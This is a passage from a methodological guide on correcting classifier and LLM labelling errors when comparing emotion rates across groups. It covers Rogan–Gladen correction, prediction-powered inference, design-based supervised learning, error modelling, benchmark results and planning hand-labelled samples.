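| True rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Observed rate | 11.5% | 17.8% | 6.3 points |
| Corrected with each group's own FPR | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Corrected with an FPR of 0.085 for both | 4.9% | 15.1% | 10.2 points |

The last row uses the average FPR, which researchers would get by testing the classifier on both groups together. That correction is worse than none, because it treats the whole gap as real and enlarges it. Yeste and Rosso found the same problem in real texts, where correcting counts with error rates measured on all documents together made some differences between manifestos and news up to 3.9 times too large.

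With a single-label classifier, researchers have to use the confusion matrix to solve such equations for all the emotions at once. The matrix must also come from the group being corrected. In the earlier example with anger and sadness, correcting group C with group A's matrix would give 15% for each emotion, although 10% of C's posts are angry and 20% are sad.

The error rates are themselves estimates, so the corrected rate is less certain than it looks. If people label 500 random posts from group B, about 50 will be angry, and the corrected rate will have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. Counting the angry posts among those 500 would give a standard error of 1.3 points. The Rogan–Gladen formula is less precise here because it ignores how many of the 500 posts people labelled as angry. It is more useful when the labelled posts are not a random sample, for example when a team collected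 angry and other posts separately, as long as the error rates still apply to the posts being counted.

The formula also works only if the classifier does clearly better than guessing. For the weakest model in Zhang and Martinez's tests, TPR − FPR was 0.09, so the correction would multiply any chance error in the observed rate by 11. The corrected rate can also be negative if the observed rate is below the FPR. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers were similar, with an estimated FPR of 0.032, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

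To get a confidence interval, that study redrew its sample of papers and its error rates 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time. A study of posts could do the same, but redraw authors rather than individual posts, since posts by one person tend to be alike.

### Adjusting the total directly

*Prediction-powered inference* skips the error rates and measures how far the classifier's total is off:

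1. The classifier labels every post in the group.
2. People label a random sample of the posts without seeing the classifier's labels.
3. Researchers subtract the classifier's rate in the sample from the hand-labelled rate.
4. They add this gap to the classifier's rate for all posts.

Suppose people label 500 posts from group B and find 52 angry ones (10.4%), while the classifier marks 94 of the same posts as angry (18.8%). The classifier's rate is 8.4 points higher than the human rate. Across all the group's posts, the classifier marks 17.8% as angry, and subtracting 8.4 points gives a corrected rate of 9.4%. Researchers then do the same for group A with its own sample and subtract one corrected rate from the other.

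This plain version can be less precise than ignoring the classifier. Each post on which the classifier and the annotators disagree adds noise, and in group B they disagree on about 14% of posts. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight λ, which controls how much the classifier influences the result:

corrected rate = h + λ × (q − s)

Here h is the hand-labelled rate in the sample, s is the classifier's rate in the sample and q is its rate for all posts. A weight of 0 uses the hand labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the plain correction. According to *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024), the best weight is closely related to the correlation between hand labels and predictions.

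When unlabelled posts far outnumber labelled ones, the best weight for yes-or-no labels is the share of angry posts among those the classifier marks as angry minus the share among the rest. In group B, these shares are 39% and 4%, so the weight is about 0.36. The sample happened to contain slightly too many posts that the classifier marks as angry, so the method lowers the hand-labelled rate from 10.4% to 10.4 + 0.36 × (17.8 − 18.8), or 10.0%.

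*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the gain as an *effective sample size*, the number of hand labels that would give an equally narrow interval without a classifier. For 500 labelled posts from group B and a very large number of unlabelled ones, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error, percentage points | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6 | 130 |
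| Plain correction (weight 1) | 1.6 | 340 |
| Hand labels alone (weight 0) | 1.3 | 500 |
| Best weight (0.36) | 1.2 | 630 |

Running this classifier on millions of posts therefore adds only as much precision as about 130 extra hand labels. A classifier with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.02 would raise the effective sample size to about 1,800. In very large samples, the corrected estimate with the best weight is never less precise than hand labels alone. In small samples, researchers have to estimate the weight from few labels and may get it wrong.

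### Correcting each post

Researchers who want to adjust a comparison for age or topic need a value for every post, not only a total. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced *design-based supervised learning* (DSL) for this purpose. In one of its simulations, a regression used uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

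DSL starts with a random sample for hand-labelling, in which each post has a known chance π of selection. Researchers then train a model that predicts the hand label from the classifier's label and other information, such as the group. They do this in several rounds, so that the model predicting a post has never seen that post's own hand label. Finally, they replace each post's label with

ỹ = g + (R / π) × (y − g)

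where g is the model's prediction, y is the hand label (1 for angry, 0 for not angry), and R is 1 if people labelled the post and 0 if they didn't.

Suppose people label 1% of posts, and the model gives one post a prediction of 0.2. If nobody labelled the post, its corrected value is 0.2. If people labelled it as angry, the value is 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.01, or 80.2, and if they labelled it as not angry, it is −19.8. The last two values make no sense for a single post, but each labelled post stands for 100 posts, so the averages that a regression uses are unbiased. Poor predictions make these averages noisier but do not bias them.

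This guarantee depends mainly on the selection probabilities, which must be known and greater than zero for every post. They can differ between posts, so a team can label 10% of the posts that the classifier marks as angry and 1% of the rest, as long as it uses the right π for each post. It can't label only the marked posts, because the rest would have no chance of selection. Labels from an earlier project don't qualify either if they cover other posts, such as last year's. Prediction-powered inference requires the same kind of sample, and its simple version assumes that every post had an equal chance of selection.

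### Modelling the errors

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a different correction, *maximum likelihood adjustment*. Researchers specify how the true rate of anger and the classifier's errors each depend on the group and other variables. The true label is known for hand-labelled posts. For the rest, the chance that the classifier marks a post as angry follows the formula for the observed rate, using the true rate and error rates of the post's group.

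Software then finds the true rates and error rates that make all the observed labels, from people and from the classifier, most probable. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method uses the number of sampled posts that are angry. In the example, its standard error for group B would be about 1.2 points, the same as with the best weight.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the method with three others in simulations with 100 to 400 hand labels and classifiers that were only 72% to 74% accurate. Only this method gave consistent estimates in all four scenarios, including those in which errors depended on another variable in the regression. Two of the other methods failed whenever the classifier's label was the outcome, and the third was not designed for that case. When errors in the outcome depended on a predictor, however, the method needed a large dataset to do much better than hand labels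 alone. Its confidence intervals could also be inaccurate when there were few hand labels.

Maximum likelihood adjustment needs a correct model of the classifier's errors. If swearing causes false positives and is related to a predictor in the regression, leaving it out of the error model can bias the result. DSL doesn't need an error model, but researchers must know the probability that each post was selected for labeling. DSL seems safer for researchers who can choose which posts to label, because they can set those probabilities. For those who inherited labels and don't know how the posts were chosen, an error model may be the only option.

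Researchers can also use hand labels to test whether errors differ between groups, by checking whether the error model fits significantly better when it includes group as a variable. With a small sample, this test can easily miss a real difference, so a nonsignificant result doesn't justify pooling the groups' error rates.

### Do the corrections work in practice?

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared prediction-powered inference with DSL on four text datasets. A BERT model and three LLMs labelled the texts, and the researchers used the labels as outcomes in regressions. They gave each method at least 200 expert labels, because the corrections were unstable with fewer.

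On average, both methods came closer to the result of labelling every text by hand than the expert sample alone did. DSL usually had the smaller error, but on a dataset about misinformation it did worse than the expert sample alone at every sample size. The researchers could not explain why. It is therefore sensible to report both the corrected estimate and the estimate from hand labels alone.

Baumann and colleagues got less encouraging results when they tested 21 ways of using 25 to 1,000 hand labels on the hypotheses described earlier. Keeping the LLM's labels for every text without a hand label produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. *Confidence-driven inference*, which directs annotators to the texts that the LLM is likely to get wrong and corrects for this selection, reduced the rate to the intended 5% with only 100 hand labels. DSL also reduced it considerably.

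The corrections also missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Some of that increase reflects uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis ignores. Treating thousands of LLM labels as facts produces narrow intervals, which make both real and false differences more likely to be detected. The lowest overall risk of a wrong conclusion, about 20%, came from using 1,000 hand labels and no LLM.

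That result may be less discouraging for studies of social media. The datasets contained at most about 10,000 texts, so 1,000 hand labels covered at least a tenth of the texts used to calculate the "right" answer. With millions of unlabelled posts, a classifier can contribute more, although its accuracy still limits the gain.

Yeste and Rosso's test comes closest to comparing language communities. Uncorrected counts revealed 49% of the significant differences between documents from nine languages, and correcting each language's estimate with its own annotated documents raised this to 86%. With about 20 annotated documents per language, the correction already outperformed uncorrected counts on the clearest differences. Documents averaged 28 sentences, so that requires labelling about 560 sentences per language.

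When fewer labelled documents are available, Yeste and Rosso suggest dividing every measured difference by the average ratio of measured to true differences in the labelled data. If that ratio is 60%, a measured gap of 3 points becomes 5. This restores the size of differences on average, but it also enlarges false differences caused by unequal errors.

In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether an LLM's probabilities are more useful than its final labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B labeled opinions in news sentences, hate speech in comments, and types of protest event. Using probabilities instead of labels reduced the error of the corrected regression results in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8% with the plain correction and by 0.6% to 4.1% with DSL. Without a correction, probabilities were better in only five of the nine.

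The plain correction often made estimates worse, as it did in the example. With final labels, it was less accurate than hand labels alone in all six comparisons on hate speech and protests. DSL with probabilities was more accurate than hand labels alone in all nine comparisons. For protests, however, the uncorrected LLM labels were the most accurate, with a typical error of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 after DSL.

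A correction based on a small hand-labelled sample replaces the classifier's bias with sampling noise, so it isn't worthwhile if the bias is small. However, researchers need hand labels to measure the bias. Wang and Li didn't test emotion classification, but saving the classifier's probabilities takes almost no effort.

### When annotators make mistakes

The methods so far treat the hand labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) tested what happens when those labels contain errors. In simulations with 50,000 texts, two annotators labelled a tenth of the texts and made more mistakes on difficult ones. DSL based on their majority vote gave badly biased regression results, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. Voting didn't help because the annotators tended to be wrong about the same texts.

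Their solution adds a third step to the labelling, in which an expert adjudicates a random subset of the annotated texts. The expert's labels correct the annotators' labels, which then correct the classifier. This removed the bias, and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. In the two easier scenarios, the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. In the hardest, with poor annotators and few expert decisions, it was only about 1% lower. The expert must also check some texts on which the annotators agree, because annotators can agree on a wrong label.

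For emotions, the people who wrote the posts could perhaps take the expert's place. Researchers would ask a random subset of them what they had meant to express and use the answers to correct readers' labels. But many people decline to take part. If people who hide their anger are less willing to answer, researchers no longer know the selection probabilities, and the correction is no longer guaranteed to work.

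### Planning the hand labels

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to plan the hand-labelled sample around the groups they want to compare. The table gives the 95% margin of error for the difference between groups A and B, assuming equal sample sizes and very many unlabelled posts.

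| Hand-labelled posts per group | Hand labels alone | With the classifier, best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±3.7 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.6 points |
| 8,000 | ±0.9 points | ±0.8 points |

Researchers who expect a difference of 2 points therefore need at least 2,000 labelled posts per group, with or without this classifier. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing the hand labels first. If those labels are enough to answer the question, the classifier is unnecessary.

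The earlier method of labelling extra posts that the classifier marks as angry adds little precision here. A random sample of 500 posts from group B contains about 89 posts marked as angry. Labelling 180 marked and 320 unmarked posts instead would reduce the standard error from 1.2 to 1.1 points. Fang and colleagues recommend a balanced mix of categories for testing an LLM, but a balanced sample overstates rare emotions unless researchers record the selection probabilities and use them in the analysis.

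The correction should not use the same posts that were used to choose a prompt or threshold. The chosen version will fit those posts unusually well, so the gap between classifier and annotators will look too small. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labelled texts to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose among them and 20% to 30% for the final test. A larger final share would make sense for a correction, because the precision of the result depends on it. Fang and colleagues also list free software, including ppi_py for prediction-powered inference and dsl for DSL.

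When researchers can't label posts by hand, they can still calculate how much classifier error it would take to erase a difference between groups. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) compared users who said they had ADHD with users who said they were autistic. For each symptom that distinguished the groups, it lowered the higher-scoring group's scores in steps of one percentage point, up to 50%, until the difference disappeared or reversed. This *tipping-point analysis* doesn't correct the errors, but it can identify differences that deserve little trust, such as one that disappears after a 3% cut.

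### Preventing unequal errors

Corrections are more precise when the classifier makes fewer errors. Annotators who know a group's language and slang can help prevent some of these errors, and their knowledge matters even more when researchers use a correction, because the corrected result depends on their labels. Training on posts from every group also helps but doesn't guarantee equal error rates, as Srirag and colleagues found for Indian English.

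In Yeste and Rosso's study, thresholds chosen for the whole collection gave nearly the right overall total but the wrong totals for individual languages. Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct the totals, but it usually can't make both error rates equal across groups. Suppose raising the threshold for group B lowers its FPR from 0.12 to 0.05, the same as in group A, but also lowers its TPR from 0.70 to 0.55. The observed rates are then 11.5% in A and 10.0% in B, so B looks calmer even though the two groups are equally angry.

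Group B's total is correct at this threshold only when 10% of its posts are angry. If 20% were angry, the classifier would label only 15% as angry. Researchers would have to label new posts and reset the threshold whenever the true rate changed, and those labels would be better used to calculate a correction.

### Differences that a correction leaves in place

A correction makes the classifier's totals match what annotators would have found if they had labelled every post. Wang and Li point out that it cannot remove errors that the annotators' labels share. For example, if annotators apply different standards to different groups, the corrected comparison will include that difference, however many posts they label.

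In Yeste and Rosso's data, annotators found at least one value in 86% of the Hebrew sentences but in only 30% of the French and English ones. Some of this gap probably reflects differences in how the nine teams annotated, and correcting each language with its own team's labels preserves those differences. The 86% success rate for the corrected comparisons is also measured against these labels, so the method gets some credit for reproducing differences between the teams.

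In the earlier example of German and Indian annotators, a perfect correction based on each country's own labels would still make anger look three times as common in Indian posts, instead of 1.5 times. Researchers can avoid this by having both panels label random samples from both countries, then correcting the classifier once with each panel's labels.

Measurement equivalence still needs to be tested separately, even if the two results agree. If the panels disagree about which country's posts are angrier, researchers should publish both results, because more labels from either panel would make that panel's estimate more precise without resolving the disagreement.
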